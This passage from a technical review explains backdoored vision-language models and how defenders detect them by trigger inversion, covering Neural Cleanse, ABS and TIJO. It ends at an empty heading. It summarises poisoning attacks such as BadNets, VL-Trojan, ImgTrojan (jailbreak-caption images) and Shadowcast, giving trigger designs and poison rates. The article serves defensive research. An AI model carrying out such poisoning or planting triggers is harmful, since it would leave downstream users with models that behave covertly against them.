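# Detecting backdoors in trained vision-language models: trigger inversion and model scanning

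## What is a backdoored vision-language model, and what does it mean to inspect the model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together, for instance to caption a photograph or answer a question about it. A backdoored VLM works normally unless its input contains a particular signal, which an attacker linked during training to an output of the attacker's choice. Training a VLM is expensive, so many users download a finished one from a public repository and never see its training data. Inspecting a model means trying to determine, without that data, whether someone planted a backdoor in it.

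In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made such a model from BLIP-2, a captioning and question-answering VLM. They copied 3,000 ordinary image-caption pairs, added a 20-by-20-pixel patch to each copied image, and inserted the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" into its caption. Then they trained BLIP-2 on both the originals and the copies. On unpatched photographs from Flickr8k, a standard captioning dataset, the altered model never produced the phrase and its captions were as good as those of an untampered model (115.0 against 113.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions), so a user who tried it only on ordinary photographs would notice nothing wrong. When the patch was added to the photographs, the phrase appeared in 99.9% of captions, inside an otherwise sensible description.

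### Backdoor, trigger, target

The backdoor is the planted behaviour, the trigger is whatever in the input activates it, and the target is the output the attacker wants. Write f₀ for the clean model, f for the backdoored one and T for the operation that adds the trigger. The attacker wants f(x) ≈ f₀(x) on every ordinary input x, and f(T(x)) equal to the target. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who accepts a model only if it reaches a set accuracy on the user's own held-out images. A backdoored model that meets the first condition passes this test, because none of those images contains the trigger.

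A trigger can be an image pattern, a piece of text, or a combination of the two. A dual-key backdoor activates only when an image trigger and a text trigger are both present. In a classifier, the target is a class. In other VLMs, it may be an embedding (the vector a model uses to represent an image, a text or a token), a fixed string, or a kind of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests.

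The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, defined it for classifiers, where success means the model outputs the target label. For free text, researchers also need a rule for which outputs count as successes. Lyu and colleagues counted outputs that contain their target phrase. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) targeted compliance with harmful requests rather than a fixed phrase, so they had ChatGPT label each response. Its labels agreed with human judgment on 91% of a sample.

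An ASR also means little without the rate on untriggered inputs. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of twelve attacks, reports both. In one of its tests, a small patch was supposed to make LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open generative VLM, comply with harmful requests, and the model complied with 32.3% of them when the patch was present. That figure alone overstates the patch's effect, because the same model complied with 26.1% without the patch, and the original LLaVA complied with 35.6%.

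### Three kinds of model and where images meet text

A dual encoder scores how similar an image and a text are. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns the image into an embedding u, another turns the text into an embedding v, and the score is their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). According to *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), CLIP's developers take a batch of N matching pairs, form the N(N − 1) mismatched pairs, and train the encoders to raise the scores of the matching pairs and lower those of the mismatched ones. To classify images, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and picks the class whose sentence scores highest. The encoders process images and text separately until this comparison, so an attacker can alter one encoder without changing the other. Many users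 also take just the image encoder and train a small classifier on its embeddings, and that classifier inherits any backdoor in the encoder.

Older visual question answering (VQA) models choose their output from a fixed list of answers. They encode the image and the question separately, then a joint network combines the encodings to pick the answer. An attacker may have altered either encoder or the joint network. Because these models are classifiers, a scanner can test each answer on the list as a possible target.

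A generative VLM outputs free text. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, one for each region of the image. A projector, usually a small network, maps those vectors into the embedding space of a language model. The projected vectors and the embeddings of the prompt's words form one sequence, and the language model writes its answer token by token, each token conditioned on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. LLaVA follows this design, with CLIP's image encoder as its vision encoder. Some models, such as OpenFlamingo, instead feed image features into the language model through extra cross-attention layers. Both designs have too many possible outputs to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token strings.

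Any of the three components can carry the backdoor, so finding one component clean does not rule out a backdoor in the model. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) lists the vision encoder, the projector and the language model as points of attack, and notes that an attacker could train the projector alone with everything else frozen. In the *BackdoorVLM* experiments with a patch trigger on 5% of the training data, training only LLaVA's vision encoder gave an attack success rate of 99.8% when the target was a canned refusal, and training only the language model gave 99.6%. The choice of component mattered more for other targets. Making the model describe every triggered image as if it were one particular other image worked better through the encoder (85.6% against 45.7%), while swapping one concept for another worked better through the language model (64.0% against 41.4%).

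A backdoor planted through one modality can also be triggered through another. Wang and colleagues started with generative VLMs that already had a text trigger. The language model receives image vectors and word vectors in the same sequence, so they searched for a small change to the image that would make the vision encoder and projector output a vector close to the trigger word's embedding. The altered images triggered the backdoor even though the prompt was clean and no one had poisoned any images. The researchers knew the text trigger in advance, which an inspector does not, but the result suggests that a search over images can find a backdoor planted through text, and that the trigger it finds may look nothing like the attacker's.

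### Defending the data, the input or the model

Defences differ in what the defender holds and in when they act.

| Level | What the defender holds | When the defence acts |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training set, and usually control of the training | Before or during training |
| Input | A running model and each query as it arrives | At every use |
| Model | The finished weights | Once, before deployment |

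Most work on VLMs so far belongs to the first two rows. *Beyond Static Cues* (2026) describes two recent methods, BYE and TCAP, that flag suspicious samples using statistics of the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. BYE uses these statistics to filter poisoned examples out of a training set. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) changes the training instead. The model sees each image in two versions, one with perturbed blocks, and the training loss pushes the two outputs apart, because a backdoor response tends to stay the same when the rest of the image changes. At the input level, SRD perturbs incoming images to break the link between trigger and response.

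Methods from image classification do not carry over easily to vision-language models. Lyu and colleagues tried two data filters against their captioning backdoor. One of them, Beatrix, looks for anomalies class by class, but a captioning model has no classes. Beatrix found 3.57% of the poisoned samples. The attack success rate was still 99.9% after either filter.

Someone who downloads a checkpoint cannot filter the training data, because whoever built the model kept it. They can use an input-level defence, but it has to run on every query and does not show whether the model is backdoored. Model-level detection tries to determine this without any examples of the trigger.

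### What a model-level defender may have

Inspecting a model starts with its weights. A defender who has them can search for a trigger by optimisation, using gradients, and can record what happens inside the network on any input. Most methods also use a small set of clean images. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 photographs from COCO, a public image collection, and its results hardly changed with 100 or 1,000.

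They also require a reference model, meaning a model of the same architecture that the defender takes to be clean. They use the original developer's official release. A downloaded model differs from that release because somebody fine-tuned it, and nearly all fine-tuning is harmless, so the detector has to tell suspicious differences from innocent ones. The reference may also be backdoored. Jia and colleagues consider both a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it, and the provider who trained the encoder. If the provider is the attacker, the official release is itself the backdoored model.

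Finally, the defender may have a list of possible targets. For a classifier or an older VQA model, the list comes with the model. For an image encoder, the list depends on what people later build with it. Jia and colleagues' attacker picks a target class in a future task, such as "stop sign" in traffic-sign recognition, and an inspector who has only the encoder may not know that task exists. For a generative VLM there is no list, so the defender can only guess what an attacker might want.

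### How to count a detector's hits and misses

Suppose a detector gives each of nine models a suspicion score. The four backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and the five clean models score 0.6, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A defender who flags every model scoring above 0.5 flags two backdoored models and one clean one.

- Precision is the share of flagged models that really are backdoored: 2 of 3, or 67%.
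- Recall is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags: 2 of 4, or 50%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags: 1 of 5, or 20%.
- AUC ignores the threshold. It is the chance that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one. Of the 20 possible pairs, the backdoored model scores higher in 17, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5.

Precision depends on how many clean models are in the pool. With 100 clean models instead of five, and the same false positive rate, the defender would flag 20 clean models along with the two backdoored ones, and precision would fall to 9%. Ge and colleagues report 100% precision and 97.3% recall on 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, an even mix that no public repository is likely to have. Their detector also uses a different kind of AUC, which compares image-by-image scores from the suspect model with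 those from the reference. It flags the suspect if this AUC is 0.8 or more.

### The attacks that serve as test cases

Studies of detection make their own backdoored models, and the same few attacks recur. BadNets is the simplest. The attacker puts a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels; in Gu and colleagues' best-known example, a yellow Post-it note makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint pattern into the whole image instead. The difference matters in generative VLMs. When about 1% of the training data was poisoned, *BackdoorVLM* found an ASR of 97.3% for Blended and 0% for the patch, with LLaVA and a canned refusal as the target. (At 5% the patch worked too.)

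BadEncoder, by Jia and colleagues, alters a pre-trained image encoder so that any image with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as a sample image of the target class, while clean images keep their old embeddings. VL-Trojan, by Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), poisons the instruction-and-answer data on which developers fine-tune a generative VLM. Its trigger is an image patch, a short string of characters, or both. The vision encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning and an ordinary patch barely changes its output, so the attacker first optimises the patch to push triggered images away from clean ones in embedding space. With 116 poisoned samples, VL-Trojan reached an attack success rate of 99.8%.

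In ImgTrojan, the trigger is an entire photograph. Tao and colleagues replaced the captions of a few training images with a jailbreak prompt, a text designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. After training, the model responded to any of those images much as it would to the typed prompt, and it handled other images normally.

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) differs from all of these because it needs no trigger when the model is in use. It changes each pixel in photographs of, for example, healthy meals by at most 8/255 of its range, so that the vision encoder gives them nearly the same embedding as junk food. It then pairs these images with captions about nutritious food. A model fine-tuned on such pairs describes junk food as healthy, even in unaltered photographs. In another task, 50 poisoned samples were enough to make LLaVA-1.5 identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in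 over 95% of new test photographs.

Ge and colleagues nevertheless describe the pixel changes as triggers, and *BackdoorVLM* lists ShadowCast among attacks with an image trigger. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the changes exist only in the training images, so a method that searches for a pattern an attacker can add to any picture has no planted pattern to recover. The subject of the photograph, such as junk food, could be called the trigger, but it is not a pattern of that kind. A detector that flags ShadowCast models has found evidence of poisoned training, which is a broader category than backdoors.

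## How does trigger inversion expose a backdoor in a classifier?

Trigger inversion is a search for an input change that makes a suspect model show backdoor behaviour. Most later methods build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a method designed for image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* assumes that the defender has some correctly labelled clean images but does not know which class an attacker might have targeted.

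Trigger inversion works because a backdoor reduces the change needed to move any image into the attacker's target class. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, a single change that makes the model classify every sign as a speed limit has to be large, because it must override whatever each image shows. But if the attacker trained the model to answer "speed limit" whenever a certain 4-by-4-pixel square appears, changing 16 pixels is enough for any sign. The defender therefore estimates, for each class, the smallest change that sends all images to that class, and looks for a class that needs a much smaller change than the others.

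### Finding the smallest trigger for one class

A formula describes how to stamp a trial trigger on a clean image x:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here Δ is a pattern the size of the image, and m is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pattern replaces the original pixel where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. Fractional values blend the two, so if m is 0.1, an original value of 200 and a pattern value of 100 give 190. An attacker's patch needs only zeros and ones, but the mask has to allow fractions because gradient descent works by small adjustments.

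For a candidate class y, the defender then solves

minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ·‖m‖₁, averaged over the clean images.

The first term is the classification loss (cross-entropy), which is small when the model f assigns x' to class y with high probability. The second is λ times the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of the mask's values, so a solid 4-by-4 patch has a norm of 16. The search uses gradients to update only m and Δ and keeps the model's weights fixed.

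Without the second term, the search would succeed for every class, since the defender could cover the whole image with a picture of that class, such as a speed-limit sign. The defender therefore also needs to know how much of the image the trigger had to cover. If λ is too large, the mask shrinks to nothing and the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still sends over 99% of the clean images to the candidate class. They repeat the search for every class, which gives one mask per class.

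### Testing for an abnormally small mask

Suppose a model has five classes and their masks have norms of 100, 95, 105, 98 and 20. The last norm looks suspiciously small, and the outlier test measures how far it is from the others.

1. The median of the five norms is 98.
2. Their distances from the median are 2, 3, 7, 0 and 78. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.
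3. Multiplying 3 by 1.4826 gives about 4.45. This constant makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.
4. The last class lies 78 / 4.45 ≈ 17.5 deviations from the median. None of the others lies more than 1.6 away.

The result of the final division is the anomaly index. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask norm is below the median. They use medians because an outlier barely changes them. The same five norms have a mean of 83.6 and a standard deviation of about 32, so a test based on those values would miss the last class, which is just under two standard deviations from the mean.

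The threshold is less reliable when the masks are nearly the same size. With norms of 100, 99, 101, 100 and 97, the median absolute deviation is 1, and the last class gets an index of 2.02, just above the threshold of 2, although its mask is only 3% smaller than the median. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that this threshold sometimes gives very high false positive rates, and measures AUC instead.

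The test also works only if most classes are clean. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 classes in a traffic-sign model, the small masks no longer stood out as anomalies. The search still found a smaller mask for every targeted class than for any clean one.

### What the method recovered

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four had BadNets backdoors with a white square as the trigger. The other two came from an earlier study of the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to activate particular neurons. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. The test was less precise at identifying the target class. In a model that recognises 1,283 faces, it flagged the target class along with 23 others.

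The recovered triggers were smaller than the originals, in some cases by a factor of ten:

| Model | Norm of the attacker's mask | Norm of the recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 25 | 23 |
| Faces (65 people) | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the Trojan Attack models, it appeared elsewhere and looked different. All the recovered triggers still had an attack success rate above 97.5%. A recovered trigger can differ from the original because the search finds the smallest pattern that sets off the backdoor, and a model may respond to patterns its attacker never used.

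An inexact copy of the trigger can still help repair a model. Wang and colleagues added the recovered triggers to clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on these images for one pass. Afterwards, the attacker's original trigger worked on at most 6.7% of images.

### Searching over words

Words can't be changed gradually the way pixels can. A text model works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each. Gradient descent can move an embedding in any direction, but the result will almost never be the embedding of an actual token, so nobody could type it.

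Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the gradient to choose between tokens instead. They wanted a short phrase that, added to any input, makes a model give a chosen output. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and replaces one token at a time. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token at position i, and L the average loss for the chosen output over a batch of inputs. Near eᵢ, a first-order Taylor approximation gives the loss after swapping in a token with embedding e':

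L(e') ≈ L(eᵢ) + (e' − eᵢ)ᵀ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ. L(eᵢ) is the same for every candidate, so the best replacement from the set V of all token embeddings is

argmin over e' in V of (e' − eᵢ)ᵀ ∇L.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the current token is at (0, 0), and the gradient of the loss is (2, −1). A candidate token at (1, 1) has a predicted change in loss of 2 − 1 = 1, so it is predicted to raise the loss. Candidates at (0, 2) and (−1, 0.5) have predicted changes of −2 and −2.5, so the one at (−1, 0.5) is the best of the three. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes one gradient computation plus one dot product per token, which is far less computation than running the model on each candidate.

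The approximation is accurate only near the current embedding, and the embeddings of other tokens may be far away. Wallace and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps several of the best-scoring candidates for each position, runs the model to measure their actual loss, and continues from the best combinations. For one sentiment classifier, this search found the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

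A defender can look for a planted phrase with the same formula that is used to attack ordinary models, trying each possible target in turn. Another approach is to search over a weighted mixture of all tokens, which can change gradually. Shen, Liu and colleagues, in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, compute the weights with a softmax function and lower its temperature during the search. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on fewer tokens, so the mixture moves towards actual words.

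### Triggers that nobody planted

A model without a backdoor can still have a natural trigger, an input change that acts like a backdoor trigger. Wallace and colleagues found one in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence changed 99.43% of "entailment" cases to "contradiction".

Image classifiers have similar weaknesses. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern that changes a clean classifier's answer on most images. The pattern could alter each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For six well-known networks, they found patterns that changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images. The search had no target class, yet the networks assigned most of the altered images to a few "dominant labels". The researchers suggest that these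 labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from anywhere. Neural Cleanse looks for classes that are easy to reach, so a dominant label in a clean model could look like a backdoor target.

Natural triggers can also be small patches with a specific target. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found one in a clean VGG16 classifier that covers 0.9% of the image and sends 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to one class (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*). A planted trigger they show for comparison covers 4.6%. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models from the internet, with at least one in every model, and attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. For example, if one person wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph, the glasses may become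 a trigger for that person's name (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022, *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*).

Trigger inversion can also find a natural feature instead of the planted trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, trained a classifier to answer "airplane" whenever a yellow rectangle appeared, then ran Neural Cleanse on it from different random starting points. The search found something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs. In the other 40%, it found a pattern resembling a wing, which also makes a model answer "airplane" but isn't necessarily unusually small.

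So a working trigger does not prove that anyone implanted a backdoor. *UNICORN* (2023), a later inversion method, still classifies a model as backdoored if it finds a pattern that controls the model's predictions. That rule would flag the clean VGG16. Neural Cleanse uses a more careful test, which compares each class with the others in the same model, but even in a clean model, inputs may be easier to push into some classes than others.

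According to the study of the 56 models, natural and planted backdoors are equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. A defender deciding whether to deploy a model therefore has reason to worry about both. Telling them apart matters when the defender is trying to establish whether a supplier tampered with the model.

One possible check is to try the recovered trigger on a reference model. If it works equally well there, tampering is a less likely explanation, provided the reference model is clean. If it works less well, that is weaker evidence for tampering, because natural triggers also transfer only partly between models. A pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 changed the labels of 53.6% to 73.5% of images in five other networks. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue University dissertation, proposes instead comparing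 the features behind a recovered trigger with natural features.

### What the method assumes, and what later scanners changed

Neural Cleanse depends on four assumptions:

- The defender can list every possible target.
- The trigger is small and fixed.
- One trigger works on all inputs.
- Gradients can travel all the way from the model's output back to its input.

Vision-language models can violate any of these assumptions. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested Neural Cleanse as a baseline on CLIP models with learned prompts and reported that it had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing.

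Searching every target class can be slow, even for a classifier. For the 1,283-face model, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones and a random sample. For the larger models from the Trojan Attack study, which have 2,622 classes, a full search could take 17 days. A generative VLM has no list of target classes to search.

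The largest trigger that inversion can detect varies between models. In the traffic-sign model, the infected class stopped standing out once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. In the 1,283-face model, Wang and colleagues could still detect triggers covering 39%. They explain that clean classes need larger masks when a model has more classes, so a larger trigger still stands out. Liu and colleagues found that in one model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Neural Cleanse missed every trigger covering more than 6% of the image. They also question whether attackers would keep triggers small, since nobody sees the trigger until the attack begins.

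ABS, a scanner by Liu and colleagues, first varies the activation of one neuron at a time while holding the rest of that layer fixed. If a neuron strongly raises the score of one class for images of every other class, ABS flags it and searches for an input pattern that activates it. This method requires neither a small trigger nor many clean images. With one image per class, ABS detected over 90% of backdoored models in most of the settings tested. However, it assumes that a single neuron is enough to activate the backdoor, so an attack that spreads the backdoor over several interacting neurons could evade it.

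Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the pattern and has to optimise both together, so it often gets stuck in a poor solution with many faint changes. Pixel Backdoor, the method in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, drops the mask. It gives each pixel one variable for brightening and another for darkening, and passes both through a function that favours either no change or a large one. Tao and colleagues tested it on four models backdoored with WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly and so changes different pixels in each one. Neural Cleanse missed all four, with indices between 1.03 and 1.74, while Pixel Backdoor detected all four, with indices between 2.25 and 3.15. The models had apparently learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a small fixed pattern can imitate.

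A better search also finds more natural triggers. In a clean ImageNet classifier, Neural Cleanse needed to change 27,000 pixels to turn sea turtles into kangaroos, and its trigger worked on 28% of new images. Pixel Backdoor changed 822 pixels, and its trigger worked on 70%. A small trigger is therefore less suspicious when a strong optimiser finds it than when a weak one does, and it matters more to compare it with triggers for other classes or from clean models.

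An attacker can use a photo filter as the trigger, changing the colours and contrast of the whole image so that no fixed set of pixels is responsible. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier methods miss such triggers because they define the limits of their search only in pixels. Their alternative uses the model's internal features. ABS can also recover simple filters.

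A backdoor may also work only on some inputs. If the trigger turns stop signs into speed limits but doesn't affect other signs, no small pattern will make the classifier label every image "speed limit", so the standard search fails. Wang and colleagues searched each pair of source and target classes separately and found such a backdoor in a digit classifier. With 43 classes, this method takes 1,806 searches instead of 43. The standard search also fails on a dual-key backdoor, because searching over images alone cannot activate it.

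Gradients can also fail to reach the image. Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, found this problem in visual question answering models that first pass each image through an object detector. The rest of the model receives only the features of the regions the detector selects. If none of those regions contains the trial patch, no gradient reaches the patch and the search cannot improve it. Sur and colleagues tried forcing the detector to select the region around the patch, but the detector did not reliably preserve useful features of a random starting pattern, and the gradients still vanished.

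## How are an image trigger and a text trigger recovered together?

A dual-key backdoor needs both an image trigger and a text trigger in the same input, so a search over images or words alone cannot activate it. TIJO, by Sur and colleagues, searches for both triggers at once. They built it for the older kind of visual question answering (VQA) model, which picks from a fixed list of answers.

### A backdoor with two keys

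*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) introduced the attack. In their main example, the attacker places a small patch at the centre of the image and the word "consider" at the start of the question. When both are present, the model answers "wallet", regardless of the rest of the image and question. Requiring both triggers makes accidental discovery less likely, because a user is much less likely to match two triggers by chance than one.

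| Patch in the image | "consider" in the question | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal |
| Yes | No | Normal |
| No | Yes | Normal |
| Yes | Yes | "wallet" |

If a defender searches this model for an image trigger with a method such as Neural Cleanse and uses ordinary questions, the search fails because none of the questions contains "consider". Without that word, even the attacker's exact patch leaves the answers unchanged, so the search can't distinguish it from any other patch. A search over words fails in the same way if the images have no patch.

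As a simplified example, suppose the backdoor adds 10ab to the score for "wallet", where a and b measure, from 0 to 1, how closely the trial image and the trial question match their triggers. The slope with respect to a is 10b. If b = 0, that slope is zero, so gradient descent has no direction for improving the patch. If b = 0.5, the slope is 5, and improving the patch raises a, which in turn increases the slope with respect to b, 10a. A search over both triggers can therefore make progress from a weak match to either one.

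### Training a model to require both

Models do not automatically learn to require both triggers. Walmer and colleagues first poisoned 1% of the training data with examples that all contained both triggers, using a plain magenta square as the image patch. The model learned to respond to the text trigger alone, so adding the word "consider" without the square produced the answer "wallet" on 100% of questions.

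They then divided the poisoned examples into three equal parts. The first had both triggers and the answer "wallet". The second had only the patch and the third had only the word, both with correct answers. These counterexamples partly taught the model to require both triggers. The word alone still worked on 22.7% of questions, compared with 78.5% for the two triggers together.

The word is easier to learn because it reaches the model as the same token every time, while the patch has to pass through the object detector. In these experiments, the detector outputs 36 feature vectors per image, one for each region (box) it selects. The detector was not trained to detect magenta squares, and it stays frozen while the model trains. It sometimes proposes no box for the patch, and sometimes labels it as a lit screen.

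Walmer and colleagues therefore optimised the patch so that the detector would give it a chosen label. The detector labels their best patch "purple flowers". With this patch, the two triggers together worked on 98.3% of inputs, while the word alone worked on 1.1% and the patch alone on 0.2%.

To support research on defences, they released TrojVQA, a collection of 840 VQA models:

- 240 have dual-key backdoors, half with plain patches and half with optimised ones.
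- 360 have a single trigger, which is a plain patch, an optimised patch or a word.
- 240 are clean.

The models cover ten VQA architectures and four detectors. Walmer and colleagues also tried to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by training simple classifiers on histograms of each model's last-layer weights. The AUC was 0.54 for dual-key models with plain patches and 0.60 for those with optimised patches, which is little better than guessing.

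### Searching behind the detector

Let x be a clean image, q a question about it, D the detector and f the rest of the VQA model. For a candidate answer y, the defender looks for a patch p and a word w that together make the model give that answer:

minimise over p and w: ℓ(y, f(w + q, D(x + p))), averaged over a small set of clean images and questions.

Here w + q is the question with the word in front, x + p is the image with the patch on it, and ℓ is again the cross-entropy loss.

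Sur and colleagues could not solve this problem directly because, as described above, the detector blocks the gradients that should improve the patch. The image search and the word search also converge at very different speeds. They therefore dropped the patch and searched for a change in the detector's output, which they call a feature trigger. This is a vector v that the method adds to the feature vectors of the boxes:

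minimise over v and w: ℓ(y, f(w + q, D(x) + v)).

D(x) does not depend on v or w, so the gradients no longer have to pass through the detector. For each candidate answer, the search works as follows:

1. Put a filler token in front of each question, and set v to random values between 0 and 1.
2. Add v to all 36 feature vectors of each image, run f, and compute the loss for the candidate answer.
3. Change v by a gradient step, and replace the token using the gradient method of Wallace and colleagues.
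4. Stop after 15 rounds and record the loss.

The defender does not know the attacker's target, so TIJO repeats the search for every answer on the model's list and keeps the result with the lowest loss. Suppose the final losses for one model are 3.8 for "red", 4.1 for "two" and 0.02 for "wallet". "Wallet" is then the suspected target, and the v and w from that search are the suspected triggers.

TIJO then compares the model's lowest loss with those of other models, whereas Neural Cleanse would compare "wallet" with the other answers in the same model. Sur and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on results from TrojVQA models they knew to be clean or backdoored. The classifier then estimates whether a new model is backdoored.

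TIJO also puts no limit on the size of v, and it measures how well the best trigger works after a fixed number of steps, whereas Neural Cleanse measures the size of a working trigger. When Sur and colleagues added a penalty for large values of v, the AUC on dual-key models was between 0.91 and 0.92, compared with 0.92 without the penalty.

### Results on dual-key models

The table gives the AUC for TIJO, for versions of it that search in one modality only, and for two older methods.

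| Method | Plain patches | Optimised patches | All dual-key models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIJO, image and text | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| TIJO, image only | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| TIJO, text only | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight analysis | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The text-only result matches the truth table, even though the word alone sometimes activates backdoors with plain patches. Its success rate of around 20% was apparently too low for the search to detect. Shen and colleagues' text search did no better, scoring 0.48.

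The image-only version does better than the truth table suggests. Sur and colleagues trace this to a few architectures, mainly MCAN and NAS, where searching for the image trigger alone partly separated backdoored models from clean ones. They conclude that these architectures are poorly suited to dual-key backdoors. Walmer and colleagues found that the more accurate architectures, such as the large version of NAS, were less likely to respond to the word alone. Perhaps these models rely more on the patch, which would make the patch easier to find without the word.

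Joint search also works when there is only one trigger. Its AUC was 0.98 for text triggers, 0.99 for plain patches and 0.95 for optimised patches, so a defender does not need to know which modality the attacker used.

Even with an AUC of 0.92, the logistic regression misclassified about one in seven models at the best threshold. Sur and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 81.6% for a simple threshold rule. They attribute the difference to the architectures, whose losses have different ranges. All these figures come from cross-validation within TrojVQA, in which the classifier trains on four fifths of the models and is tested on the rest, so it has already learned from models with the same architectures and style of trigger.

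Inspecting each input as it arrives is a difficult alternative to recovering the triggers. Sur and colleagues tried STRIP-ViTA, which blends an incoming image with others, replaces some words in the question, and flags the input if the answer hardly varies. With the threshold set to reject 10% of clean inputs, it still accepted 65% to 77% of inputs with both triggers.

### Which parts of the method matter

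TIJO adds v to the feature vectors of all 36 boxes, even though the attacker's patch covers only a small part of the image. When Sur and colleagues added v only to the feature vector of the box that the detector rated most likely to contain an object, the AUC on dual-key models fell from 0.92 to 0.72. They suggest that the search is more likely to find the trigger when v is present in every box.

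Detection depended even more on which measure the classifier used. Sur and colleagues also recorded the inverted success rate, which is the share of clean inputs that switch to the candidate answer when the recovered triggers are added. A classifier trained on this rate had an AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.92 for one trained on the lowest loss. Joint search can find a vector and a word that change most answers even in a clean model, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

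The loss separates the models better because it also reflects confidence. If the model gives "wallet" a probability of 0.4 and every other answer less, the input counts as a success, but its loss is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. At a probability of 0.99, the input still counts as one success, but its loss is only about 0.01.

This problem arises only when the search covers both modalities. On models with a single trigger, using the success rate as evidence gave an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94 when the search covered only the trigger's modality, but 0.54 to 0.56 when it covered both. Finding a dual-key backdoor requires searching both modalities, but this also gives the search more ways to change a clean model's answer.

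### Natural triggers in clean architectures

Some clean models have a lowest loss close to zero, just like backdoored ones, so a vector and a word that nobody planted can control them almost perfectly. Sur and colleagues call these cases natural trojans and found them mostly in BAN4 and BAN8, two sizes of one design, and in an efficient version of an older design called BUTD.

A defender who uses one loss threshold for all architectures will tend to raise false alarms on these three. Comparing a suspect model only with clean models of the same architecture would help, but if the clean models also have losses near zero, the defender cannot use the loss to detect a backdoor.

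Natural triggers of this kind are also less clearly dangerous than those in image classifiers. An attacker can print and use a small patch that fools a clean classifier. The vector v, however, is a change to the detector's output, and there may be no image that produces it. If no such image exists, an attacker who can only supply images and questions can't use the trigger, even though it works perfectly in the search.

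### From the feature trigger back to a picture

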